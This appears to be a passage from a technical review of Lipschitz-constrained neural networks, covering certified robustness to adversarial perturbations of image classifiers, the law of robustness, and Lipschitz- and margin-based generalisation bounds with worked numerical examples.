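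The theorem doesn't show how to find the smooth classifier, though. Computing $f_i$ requires every possible image of class $i$. With only the training images, the classifier becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, and a new photograph of a cat may well be closer to a training photograph of a dog than to any of a cat. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, had already proved a similar result for two classes, and they expected their own construction to generalise poorly. They also measured Euclidean distances in CIFAR-10 and found that 95% of the images were at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, which in principle allows a certified radius of 2.29 for those images. This is about sixteen times the radius of 36/255 at which LipNeXt certifies most of its CIFAR-10 predictions.

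### What robust training achieves

How close do existing training methods come? Yang and colleagues compared several of them on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with ten gradient steps and a perturbation limit of 0.031. They also estimated its local Lipschitz constant by searching around each test image for the largest ratio of output change (in the 1-norm) to input change (in the maximum norm), then averaging over images. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for an image and for its perturbed copy, with a weight $\beta$. The gaps below are training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points:

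| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Lipschitz estimate | Gap | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 425.7 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26.2 | 16.3 | 49.9 |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 85.0 | 43.7 | 28.0 | 14.8 | 44.6 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13.1 | 14.5 | 42.7 |

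The most robust network was also the smoothest, but the Lipschitz estimate alone doesn't determine robustness. The gradient penalty and TRADES with $\beta=1$ gave nearly the same estimate, yet the TRADES network was twice as accurate under attack. This fits the margin certificate, in which a small Lipschitz constant helps only if the margins don't shrink with it.

More smoothness also brings diminishing returns. On Restricted ImageNet, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 cut the Lipschitz estimate from 2,145 to 397 and raised accuracy under attack from 79.9% to 82.3%. Raising it further to 6 halved the estimate, but accuracy under attack stayed at about 82% and clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 88.9%. On MNIST, the effect on accuracy depended on the network. As $\beta$ rose from 1 to 6, a small network lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 2.9 points under attack. A larger network became smoother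 without losing clean accuracy and gained 0.6 points under attack.

The last column of the table shows where adversarial training fails. The adversarially trained network classified about 93% of the perturbed training images correctly, but only 43.5% of the perturbed test images. It has therefore learned a function that is accurate and robust near most of its training images, but this robustness often doesn't carry over to new ones. The ordinary network has no such gap between training and test accuracy under attack only because it misclassifies almost all perturbed images in both sets.

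Yang and colleagues tried to close the gap with dropout. On SVHN, dropout cut the gap under attack for TRADES with $\beta=6$ from 23.9 to 6.0 points and raised accuracy under attack from 58.1% to 63.2%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the same method's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%, but it made the adversarially trained network slightly less robust and raised that network's Lipschitz estimate from 26.2 to 31.6, so it didn't help in every case. The experiments also don't show whether smoothness itself widened the gaps, because training on perturbed images changes much else about a network.

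### Functions that constrained ReLU networks can't represent

A network may also fail to learn the smooth classifier because its design can't represent it. Huster and colleagues give the example of the absolute value function $|x|$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. In the maximum norm, the first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 2, so their product is 2. They prove that no ReLU network with a smaller product can compute $|x|$, so a network whose product is limited to 1 can't represent it.

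Their proof takes a function along a line and adds up the absolute changes in its slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends. For a linear function with slope $w$, the total is $2|w|$. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4. Applying a ReLU never increases this total, and a layer with weight matrix $W$ multiplies the largest total among its units by at most $\|W\|_\infty$. A network whose layer norms multiply to $k$ therefore has a total of at most $2k$, so representing $|x|$ requires $k \ge 2$.

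The problem grows with the number of kinks. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and $-1$ and ten kinks has a total of 22, so it needs $k \ge 11$ although its Lipschitz constant is 1. Any certificate based on the product of norms is then at least eleven times too small. Analysing two layers jointly gives the correct constant for $|x|$, but Huster and colleagues found other simple functions for which the joint bound is also loose.

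They saw signs of this limit when they trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of its norms. Stronger penalties at first enlarged the certified radii, then stopped helping and only lowered the clean accuracy. The same happened on the training images, which suggests that the cause was the network's inability to fit the data smoothly enough, not overfitting.

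### Activations that preserve length

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves a Euclidean version of the limit. The result covers networks with one output, weight matrices with spectral norms of at most 1, and activations that act on each unit separately, never decrease and have slopes of at most 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. In a ReLU network, the gradient cannot grow as it passes back through the layers, and every unit that is off removes a component. The gradient therefore keeps its full length only if every unit that affects the output stays on, which makes the network linear.

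Their remedy is an activation that sorts its inputs instead of cutting them off. The simplest version, MaxMin, turns a pair $(a, b)$ into $(\max(a,b), \min(a,b))$. Sorting only reorders numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. To compute $|x|$, let the first layer produce $(x/\sqrt2,\, -x/\sqrt2)$. MaxMin turns this into $(|x|/\sqrt2,\, -|x|/\sqrt2)$, and a last layer with weights $(1/\sqrt2,\, -1/\sqrt2)$ gives

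$$\frac{|x|}{2} + \frac{|x|}{2} = |x| .$$

Both layers have spectral norm 1. If ReLU replaces MaxMin and the last layer is $(1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2)$, the network outputs only $|x|/2$. LipNeXt similarly avoids the problem by taking absolute values.

Anil and colleagues tested the activations on a task where the best 1-Lipschitz function is a high-dimensional cone and scores 1. With 512 inputs and seven layers, a ReLU network scored 0.49, a MaxMin network 0.88 and a network that sorts all the units in a layer 1.00. On MNIST, they constrained networks to a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The sorting network's Jacobian norms came close to this limit, while the ReLU network's reached only about 8, and up to a tenth of the ReLU network's units were always active.

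Anil and colleagues also proved that sorting networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded set. Their proof limits the maximum norm of all weight matrices after the first. It doesn't carry over to spectral norms, because stacking two matrices with spectral norm 1 can produce a matrix with a larger spectral norm. They left that case open, although they found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate in practice. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a universal approximation result for a class of constrained residual networks.

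### Does a constant of 1 cost accuracy?

Requiring a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not limit how accurate a network can be. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) point out that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant brings the constant to 1 without moving the decision boundary, so the network remains just as accurate and just as vulnerable to adversarial attack. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it matched 99.96% of the training labels, which requires an extremely complicated boundary.

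A Lipschitz constraint limits how quickly a network's scores can rise on either side of the decision boundary. For two classes, the signed distance to the boundary is a 1-Lipschitz function that rises as fast as the constraint allows. Its absolute value at each input is exactly the distance to the nearest point where the decision changes, so no other function with the same boundary can certify robustness to larger perturbations.

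Béthune and colleagues attribute the reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks for low accuracy to the loss function. Suppose that the nearest images of two classes are 0.2 apart and the boundary runs halfway between them. A 1-Lipschitz function that is zero on the boundary can reach at most 0.1 at these images. The log-loss there is then at least 0.64, hardly better than the 0.69 for a guess, so training may misclassify them if that lowers the loss more elsewhere. Multiplying the output by a fixed factor $\tau = 100$ inside the loss can reduce the loss at these images to about 0.00005.

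A small $\tau$ makes the loss almost linear in the output, so training maximises the average certificate, with errors counted as negative. However, Béthune and colleagues prove that the function with the best average can have an error rate arbitrarily close to one half, even if the two classes don't overlap. A large $\tau$ favours accuracy and makes the network behave more like an unconstrained one. With a well-chosen setting, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their experiments still showed a trade-off between accuracy and certified radius, and the loss parameters only determined each network's position on it.

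Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, choose this point automatically using calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual way to calibrate a trained network is to divide all its scores by a temperature $T$, chosen on held-out images. Like any rescaling, this changes neither the predictions nor the certified radii.

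LiST instead changes the constraint during training. After each pass $e$ through the data, it finds the best temperature $T_e$ and sets

$$L_{e+1} = \frac{L_e}{T_e} .$$

If the network is overconfident, $T_e$ is above 1 and the limit falls. For example, with $L_e = 40$ and $T_e = 1.25$, the next limit is 32. If the network is underconfident, the limit rises. The limit converged to the same value from four different starting values. LiST then fixes the limit and adds the held-out images to the training data.

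In one example from Chiron and colleagues, networks trained with a constant of about 32 were the best calibrated. A network trained with a constant of 1 needed rescaling by a factor of only 1.85 to be calibrated, because it was much less accurate and so should also be less confident. Training with a constant of 1 and an ordinary loss had therefore reduced accuracy, and later rescaling could not restore it. Chiron and colleagues regard the calibrated constant as a natural compromise between accuracy and robustness. But calibration on clean images doesn't measure the damage from an attack, so a user who expects attacks may prefer a smaller constant.

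### The law of robustness

The results so far concern what a network can represent and what particular training methods achieve. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of every network that fits noisy labels, whatever algorithm trained it. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input dimensions, $p$ the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the labels that the inputs can't predict. A function with an average squared training error below $\sigma^2$ must have fitted some of the noise. If its error is at most $\sigma^2 - \gamma$, then with high probability

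$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} ,$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

For MNIST, with $n = 60{,}000$, $d = 784$ and a network of $p = 1$ million parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 6.9. Reducing it to 1 takes $nd$ parameters, or about 47 million. Fitting the 60,000 labels without requiring smoothness takes only about 60,000 parameters, so a smooth fit needs about $d$ times as many.

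The law rests on three assumptions. The labels must contain noise. The network's output must change in a controlled way when its parameters change, and the parameters can't be astronomically large. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that for some constant $c$, every function with Lipschitz constant $L$ obeys

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

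For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $d = 784$ dimensions. The output of a function with Lipschitz constant $L = 1$ then typically differs from its average by only about $1/28$, so the function is nearly constant over almost all of the sphere.

To see how the law follows, suppose the labels are random, each 1 or $-1$. The average output of $f$ is at least 1 away from one of these two values. At a random input, $f$ therefore reaches that value with a probability of about $e^{-d/L^2}$ at most, ignoring constants. About half of the $n$ examples carry that label, so the probability that $f$ fits them all is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can compute infinitely many functions, but roughly $e^{p}$ small balls cover them all, again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. (The number of balls needed is the covering number.) The probability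 that any of these functions fits the labels is then at most about

$$e^{\,p - nd/L^2},$$

which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least of order $nd/p$.

Rescaling the network doesn't avoid this bound, because dividing its outputs by its Lipschitz constant raises the squared error. The predicted classes stay the same, but the outputs are no longer close to the labels 1 and $-1$. The law also doesn't contradict the smooth classifier of Yang and colleagues, which exists when the image fully determines the label.

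For points on a sphere, the law can't be improved by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, so a network can fit the data with a sum of smooth bumps, each centred on a training point and as high as that point's label. This sum fits every label, has a bounded Lipschitz constant and needs $n(d+1)$ parameters, because each of the $n$ points has $d$ coordinates and one label.

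### What the law implies in practice

The unknown constants can greatly change the bound's numerical value. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which includes a factor of $\gamma/512$ and multiplies $p$ by a logarithm. If $c = 1$, the value for the MNIST example drops from 6.9 to less than 0.014, which is too low to exclude any network. This version also requires enough examples for the given $\gamma$. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\gamma$ would have to be at least 0.63, far more noise than MNIST labels contain. The law shows how the necessary steepness scales with data and network size, but it doesn't provide a usable number for this dataset.

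Bubeck and Sellke compare their scaling law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained MNIST networks of different sizes to resist attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. If the images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150, $nd$ lies between one and ten million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than any robust network had at the time. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. It requires a guess at the effective dimension, and the experiments measured accuracy on test images under attacks limited in the maximum norm, while the law concerns training error and the Euclidean norm.

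The size given by the law is necessary for smoothness but not sufficient, so a large network may still have a large Lipschitz constant. The law also suggests that a network can avoid the bound if training stops before it starts to fit the noise. If a small student distilled from a large teacher fits the noisy labels, the bound still applies, and distillation can weaken it only by a logarithmic factor in the teacher's size.

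### Beyond the original assumptions

Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) replaces it with the much weaker assumption that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in any norm. The lower bound then falls to order $\gamma\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $\sqrt d$. In the MNIST example, $\sqrt{n/p}$ is only 0.24. Inputs that don't spread over many dimensions may allow a smooth fit with far fewer parameters, but a weaker lower bound doesn't prove such a fit exists.

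Wu and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for networks of any size:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \gamma\, n^{1/d} .$$

As the number of points in a ball grows, some must lie close together, and a function that fits their noisy labels has to change quickly between them. This effect scales with $n^{1/d}$, so it is small in high dimensions, where points can stay far apart. For 60,000 points, $n^{1/d}$ is 3 in ten dimensions but only 1.014 in 784, and doubling $n^{1/d}$ takes $2^d$ times as much data. Wu and colleagues call the loss of smoothness with more data a "curse of big data", but it applies only to functions that fit the noise. They also prove that for some distributions, any method that returns a smooth function needs a number of examples exponential in $d$ to predict well, so more data can also be necessary.

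Two papers from 2026 take the law further. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* covers networks with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the previous one. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to the gap between robust training loss and robust test loss, a link that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. Let $\hat R$ be the squared error on the clean training data. A perturbation of size $\rho$ changes the output by at most $L\rho$, so the squared error on perturbed training data is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho)^2$. On new data, no function can have an expected error below $\sigma^2$. The gap is therefore at least

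$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\right)^2 .$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $\hat R = 0.04$, $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this is 0.16. With $L = 3$ it is zero, because the steeper function may already do badly on perturbed training data. More and colleagues use the inequality to recover the order $n^{1/d}$ for the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. If they consider only functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on the perturbation size.

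This lower bound comes entirely from label noise and cannot exceed $\sigma^2$, although the gap can be larger and have other causes. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. That rate is far too low for the inequality to explain the 50-point gap that Yang and colleagues found for adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

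## Do smoother networks generalise better?

Smoother networks don't reliably generalise better. Several theorems bound a network's generalisation gap by an expression that grows with its Lipschitz constant, but for image classifiers this bound is usually far too large to be useful. In experiments, the constant distinguishes networks trained on real labels from those trained on random labels when margins are taken into account. It is much less useful for choosing between networks trained normally on the same data.

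A bound can hold without being informative. For example, every classifier has an error rate of at most 150%. An uninformative bound may still be worth computing if it is larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

If the loss hardly changes between a training example and the points around it, the training loss is a good guide to the loss on new examples that fall nearby. To make this precise, Xu and Mannor divide the set of all labelled inputs into $K$ cells before looking at the training data. They call a learning algorithm $(K, \epsilon)$-robust if, in every cell that contains a training example, the loss stays within $\epsilon$ of the loss on that example. Let $R$ be the expected loss and $\hat R$ the average loss on $n$ independent training examples, and suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and $M$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

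$$|R - \hat R| \;\le\; \epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The square root is a sampling term that allows for the training examples being spread over the cells differently from new examples.

For the proof, let $p_k$ be the probability that a new example falls into cell $k$, and $q_k$ the share of training examples in that cell. Let $a_k$ be the expected loss on new examples in the cell and $b_k$ the average loss on its training examples. Then

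$$R - \hat R = \sum_k q_k\,(a_k - b_k) + \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,a_k .$$

In every occupied cell, $a_k$ and $b_k$ differ by at most $\epsilon$, so the sum that contains $a_k - b_k$ is at most $\epsilon$. The rest is at most $M\sum_k|p_k - q_k|$. The total mismatch $\sum_k|p_k - q_k|$ is twice the largest amount by which the training set over-represents any group of cells. For one group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that the excess is at least $\lambda/2$ with probability at most $e^{-n\lambda^2/2}$. There are $2^K$ groups, so the total mismatch reaches $\lambda$ with probability at most $2^K e^{-n\lambda^2/2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the sampling term.

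The bound is useful only if there are fewer cells than examples. With $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the sampling term is $0.05M$ for 100 cells and $0.53M$ for 10,000. Above about 36,000 cells it exceeds $M$, and the bound is useless because the loss can't exceed $M$.

This requirement is hard to meet in more than a few dimensions. Suppose there are two classes, the loss is at most 1, and it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance in the maximum norm. If each input is a single number between 0 and 1, cutting the range into 100 equal intervals gives 200 cells, one for each interval and class. The loss changes by at most 0.02 within a cell, and the bound on the gap is about 0.10. With two input numbers, there are 20,000 cells of the same width and the bound is 0.76. With three, there are two million cells and the bound is 7.5.

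The theorem doesn't imply that a steep function generalises badly. For example, a classifier that learns a single threshold on a line from 50,000 examples will put the threshold very close to the best position, so the gap between its training and test error rates will be small however steeply its score rises there. Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation, but a small Lipschitz constant is not necessary.

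### A test on CIFAR-10

Cisse and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to bound the change of loss within a cell. They cover the inputs with balls of radius $\gamma/2$ and make one cell for each ball and class. Two inputs in the same ball are at most $\gamma$ apart, so their losses differ by at most $\lambda\Lambda\gamma$, where $\lambda$ is again the Lipschitz constant of the loss and $\Lambda$ that of the network. If the cover needs $C$ balls and there are $Y$ classes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

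$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \lambda\Lambda\gamma + M\sqrt{\frac{2YC\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Smaller balls reduce the smoothness term $\lambda\Lambda\gamma$ but increase the number of cells. Cisse and colleagues note that this number grows exponentially with the input dimension, which they take as a reason to keep $\Lambda$ small.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and each image has 3,072 values. In the maximum norm a ball is a cube, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ each ball spans half the range of every value. Covering all possible images therefore takes $2^{3072}$ balls, or about $10^{925}$. The sampling term is then more than $10^{460}$ times the largest possible loss.

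Larger balls don't help until $\gamma$ reaches 1. The cube of possible images has $2^{3072}$ corners, at which every value is 0 or 1, and any two corners are exactly 1 apart, so each corner needs its own ball if $\gamma$ is smaller than 1. At $\gamma = 1$, a single ball around the uniformly grey image covers the whole cube, and with $\delta = 0.01$ the sampling term falls to $0.02M$. But the smoothness term is then $\lambda\Lambda$, the full Lipschitz constant of loss and network together.

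Even for a very smooth network, the theorem with this cover still can't show that the network does better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Any two images are at most 1 apart, so each score differs by at most $\Lambda$ between them. With ten equally common classes, the average log-loss on the training set is therefore at least $\ln(1 + 9e^{-\Lambda})$, which is 1.46 for $\Lambda = 1$. The log-loss has $\lambda = 2$ in the maximum norm, so the smoothness term adds 2 and the bound is at least 3.46. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 2.30. A smaller $\Lambda$ reduces the smoothness term but raises the minimum training loss, and the total stays above 2.30 for every positive $\Lambda$.

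### Counting only the occupied cells

Almost all of the $2^{3072}$ cells will never contain a photograph. Xu and Mannor suspected that a better proof could reduce the dependence on $K$ and left this as an open problem. It was still open in 2022, when Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced $K$ by the number $T$ of cells that contain at least one training example. Their bound is

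$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \epsilon + \zeta\left((\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest loss of the trained network on any input. The old $M$ had to cover every network that the algorithm might have produced.

An earlier attempt to improve the $\sqrt K$ failed because other researchers found an error and proved that some distributions require the $\sqrt K$. Kawaguchi and colleagues avoid this obstacle because their bound depends on the training sample, so it can be large for those distributions and small for others. Their proof treats all the empty cells as one group. All of the training examples lie in occupied cells, so if there are few occupied cells, they must also contain almost all of the probability, which leaves little for the empty ones.

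The improvement can be large. If 50,000 examples fall into only ten of a billion cells, the old sampling term is about $166M$, while the new one is about $0.18\,\zeta$ (again with $\delta = 0.01$). Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that $T$ grows only like a power of $\ln n$ if the probabilities of the cells fall off exponentially.

For CIFAR-10 with $\gamma = 0.5$, the new bound is hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller but still uninformative. Although $K$ now appears only in a logarithm, the logarithm of $10 \times 2^{3072}$ is about 2,130. Even if each class filled only one cell, the sampling term would be $2.4\,\zeta$. In fact, nearly every image has a cell to itself, because two images of the same class share a cell only if exactly the same values are above one half in both. The sampling term is then about $4{,}400\,\zeta$.

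Kawaguchi and colleagues compared $T$ and $K$ on seven image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and found $T$ far smaller on all of them. With cells 0.1 wide, $T$ had to be smaller, because $K$ is $10^{3072}$ for CIFAR-10 and $T$ can't exceed the number of images. They also tried much coarser cells, reducing each image to three random weighted averages of its pixel values and grouping images with similar averages into the same cell. The images then occupied fewer than 30 cells. For 60,000 images, this makes the sampling term about $0.2\,\zeta$, or up to $0.7\,\zeta$ if each cell is divided further into ten classes.

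But the loss can vary more within a coarser cell. With hundreds or thousands of pixels and only positive weights, each random average is close to the overall brightness of the image. A cell therefore contains images of similar brightness, whatever they show, and a network's loss can differ greatly between them. The experiments compare only the numbers of cells, since $\epsilon$ is the same in the old and new bounds, so they don't show that the whole bound, including $\epsilon$, is informative for any network.

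### Averaging the change in loss

Suppose the loss is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a mistake. If a cell contains both a correctly classified training example and a point that the network gets wrong, $\epsilon$ is 1 and the bound is useless. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) proves that this happens even to the best possible classifier if the classes overlap, however finely one divides the space.

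They replace the worst cell by an average. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the largest change of loss within cell $i$, and $n_i$ the number of training examples there. The new robustness term is

$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,\epsilon_i .$$

If 1% of the training examples lie in cells with both correct and incorrect predictions, this is 0.01 instead of 1. A second version also averages within each cell, so it uses the expected change between a training example and a random new point. A third version drops the training loss and uses the expected loss in each occupied cell.

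Than and colleagues computed all these bounds for 20 published ImageNet networks, with 10,000 cells centred on randomly chosen validation images. For three of the networks, the bounds on the error rate were:

| Network | Test error | Largest change in each cell | Average change in each cell | Expected loss in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 |
| ResNet50 | 0.239 | 1.430 | 0.743 | 0.546 |
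| Swin Transformer B V2 | 0.159 | 1.342 | 0.551 | 0.444 |

The bounds that use the largest change were above 1 for all 20 networks, so they were uninformative, while those that use either kind of average were below 1. The averages depend on the unknown distribution of images, so Than and colleagues estimated them from the 50,000 validation images. With that many held-out images, however, one can measure the error rate directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than 0.007 with a probability of at most 1%. For the Swin Transformer, this gives a bound of about 0.17 instead of 0.444.

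The bounds also ranked the networks almost perfectly by accuracy. Even the uninformative bounds had a correlation of $-0.967$ with test accuracy. The robustness term can't explain this ranking, because it was at or near its maximum of 1 for every network. Apart from that term and the sampling term, the bound consists of the training error, which was about 21% for ResNet18 and 6% for the Swin Transformer. Networks with a lower training error also had a lower test error, and this accounts for much of the ranking. The gap between the two errors was about 9 percentage points for ResNet18 and 9.5 for the Swin Transformer, so the bound ranks these networks by accuracy but not by generalisation gap.

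These experiments also don't test smoothness in the Lipschitz sense, because the error rate has no finite Lipschitz constant and each cell contains over a hundred different training photographs on average. A bound by Hou et al., which Than and colleagues discuss, is closer to the original idea. It averages the network's local Lipschitz constants over the cells, weighted by the number of training examples in each, so a steep region with little data adds little. But it also contains the global constant and a term of order $\sqrt{K/n}$, so in high dimensions it is as uninformative as the original.

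### Penalising the Lipschitz constant

If smoothness reduces the generalisation gap, one could add a penalty for steepness to the training loss. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, analyse training that minimises

$$\hat R(f) + \mu\,\mathrm{Lip}(f),$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. This automatically limits the constant. A function with the same output everywhere has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so if its loss is $c$, the best function can't have a constant above $c/\mu$. For ten equally common classes, $c$ is 2.30, and a penalty of $\mu = 0.1$ therefore keeps the constant below 23.

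They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface with $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is much smaller than the number of pixels. With high probability, the average of every function with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ over $n$ random examples then differs from its expected value by at most

$$C L\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{1/(m+2)},$$

up to a factor that depends on the desired probability. The constant $C$ depends on the surface. Applied to the loss, this is a bound on the generalisation gap. Finlay and colleagues use it to prove that, as $n$ grows, the trained function approaches the one that would minimise the expected loss plus the penalty.

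The exponent comes from the same trade-off as in Xu and Mannor's theorem. An $m$-dimensional surface divides into about $r^{-m}$ cells of width $r$. A smooth function changes by about $Lr$ within a cell, and the sampling error is of order $L\sqrt{r^{-m}/n}$. The two are equal when $r = n^{-1/(m+2)}$.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of layers, because it applies to all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, whatever network computes them. But it requires very large amounts of data unless $m$ is small. For $m = 15$ and 50,000 examples, the factor that multiplies $CL$ is still about 0.6, and halving it takes more than 100,000 times as many examples. According to the paper, the best possible exponent is $1/m$, which would make little difference here.

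The theorem also assumes that training finds the best of all Lipschitz functions. A real network has a fixed architecture, and stochastic gradient descent may not find its best weights. Finlay and colleagues could penalise the gradients only at the training images, and they point out that the largest of these can be far below the true Lipschitz constant. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the networks they trained, but their experiments do show how such a penalty affects test error, as described below.

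### Counting networks instead of cells

Other bounds are based on how many substantially different functions a network can compute, as in the proof of the law of robustness, rather than on dividing the input space. If there are few such functions, it is unlikely that one of them fits the training data well by chance. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) proves a bound of this kind, with the product of the layer norms in place of the Lipschitz constant.

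Let the network have weight matrices $A_1, \dots, A_L$ and ReLU activations, and let $\|A_i\|$ be the spectral norm of $A_i$ and $\|A_i\|_{\mathrm{row}}$ the sum of the Euclidean lengths of its rows. In its simplest form, their measure of a network's complexity is

$$\mathcal R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|A_i\|\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\|A_i\|_{\mathrm{row}}}{\|A_i\|}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

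For every $\gamma > 0$, the probability of an error on a new example is then at most

$$\text{share of training examples with margin at most } \gamma \;+\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\,\mathcal R}{\gamma\sqrt n}\right),$$

plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. Here $B$ is the typical length of an input (the root mean square over the training set), and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. For residual networks, one can measure the rows of $A_i$ after subtracting the identity matrix, which favours layers that change their input only slightly.

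The product of norms comes from how the proof counts functions. The proof replaces each weight matrix with a similar one from a finite list, which slightly changes the layer's output. Later layers can magnify this error by up to the product of their spectral norms. If the product is large, the matrices in each list must be closer together to keep the error at the network's output small. The lists therefore contain more matrices, and the network counts as more complex. The input dimension no longer appears in an exponent, because the proof never covers the space of images.

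The margin $\gamma$ is necessary because the scale of the scores is arbitrary. Multiplying the last layer by ten makes both the margins and $\mathcal R$ ten times larger, so the ratio $\mathcal R/\gamma$ stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with $\gamma$ but without the norms would be false. Scaling up the weights of any network that fits its training data would shrink such a bound towards zero, even if the network performs no better than chance on new examples.

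For practical networks, however, the bound is enormous. This is partly because the product of norms is loose, but even a network whose product is exactly 1 gets a useless bound. In a network of ten orthogonal layers with 3,072 units each, every row of the weight matrices has length 1, so the ratio inside the sum is 3,072 for each layer, and $\mathcal R$ is $10^{3/2} \times 3{,}072$, or about 97,000. If the pixel values are around 0.5, a CIFAR image has a length of about 28. With 50,000 images, the bound is then roughly $12{,}000/\gamma$, even without the constants and logarithms. It would be informative only for margins in the tens of thousands, but this network's margins can't all exceed 40, since two images are never more than about 55 apart.

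### Do these measures rank networks correctly?

Bartlett and colleagues accept that their bound is too large to be a useful numerical estimate, so they look at how it varies between networks. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network for images, on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and again with random ones. It eventually fitted the training set in both cases, but random labels can't be predicted for new images, so the gap between training and test error is far larger with them. They turned off weight decay and batch normalisation so that neither would affect the comparison.

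During training, the product of norms closely followed the difference between test and training error. It was larger with random labels, as one would hope. But the product kept growing after the difference had levelled off, because continued training enlarges the scores. Dividing it by the margins removed this later growth.

The margins alone were also uninformative, because their distribution looked similar for correct and random labels. When Bartlett and colleagues divided each margin by the network's complexity $\mathcal R$ and the scale of the data, the margins for random labels became clearly smaller. These normalised margins were much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, which is consistent with MNIST being the easier dataset. However, they were about the same for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10 with random labels. The measure therefore seems rather coarse, since a network can learn something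 useful from CIFAR-100 but not from random labels.

The comparison shows that the normalised margins vary with the difficulty of the task. It doesn't show that making a network smoother will make it generalise better, because random labels require a more complicated function and also make good predictions impossible. Bartlett and colleagues also varied weight decay on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. This had no visible effect on the normalised margins, although weight decay usually improves test accuracy slightly.

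The Lipschitz constant can completely fail to predict the generalisation gap if margins are ignored. A 1-Lipschitz network trained by Béthune and colleagues fitted 99.96% of its random training labels, so its gap was almost 99 percentage points even though its Lipschitz constant was at most 1. Its margins must be small where similar images have different labels, and a measure that divides the constant by the margins would account for this.

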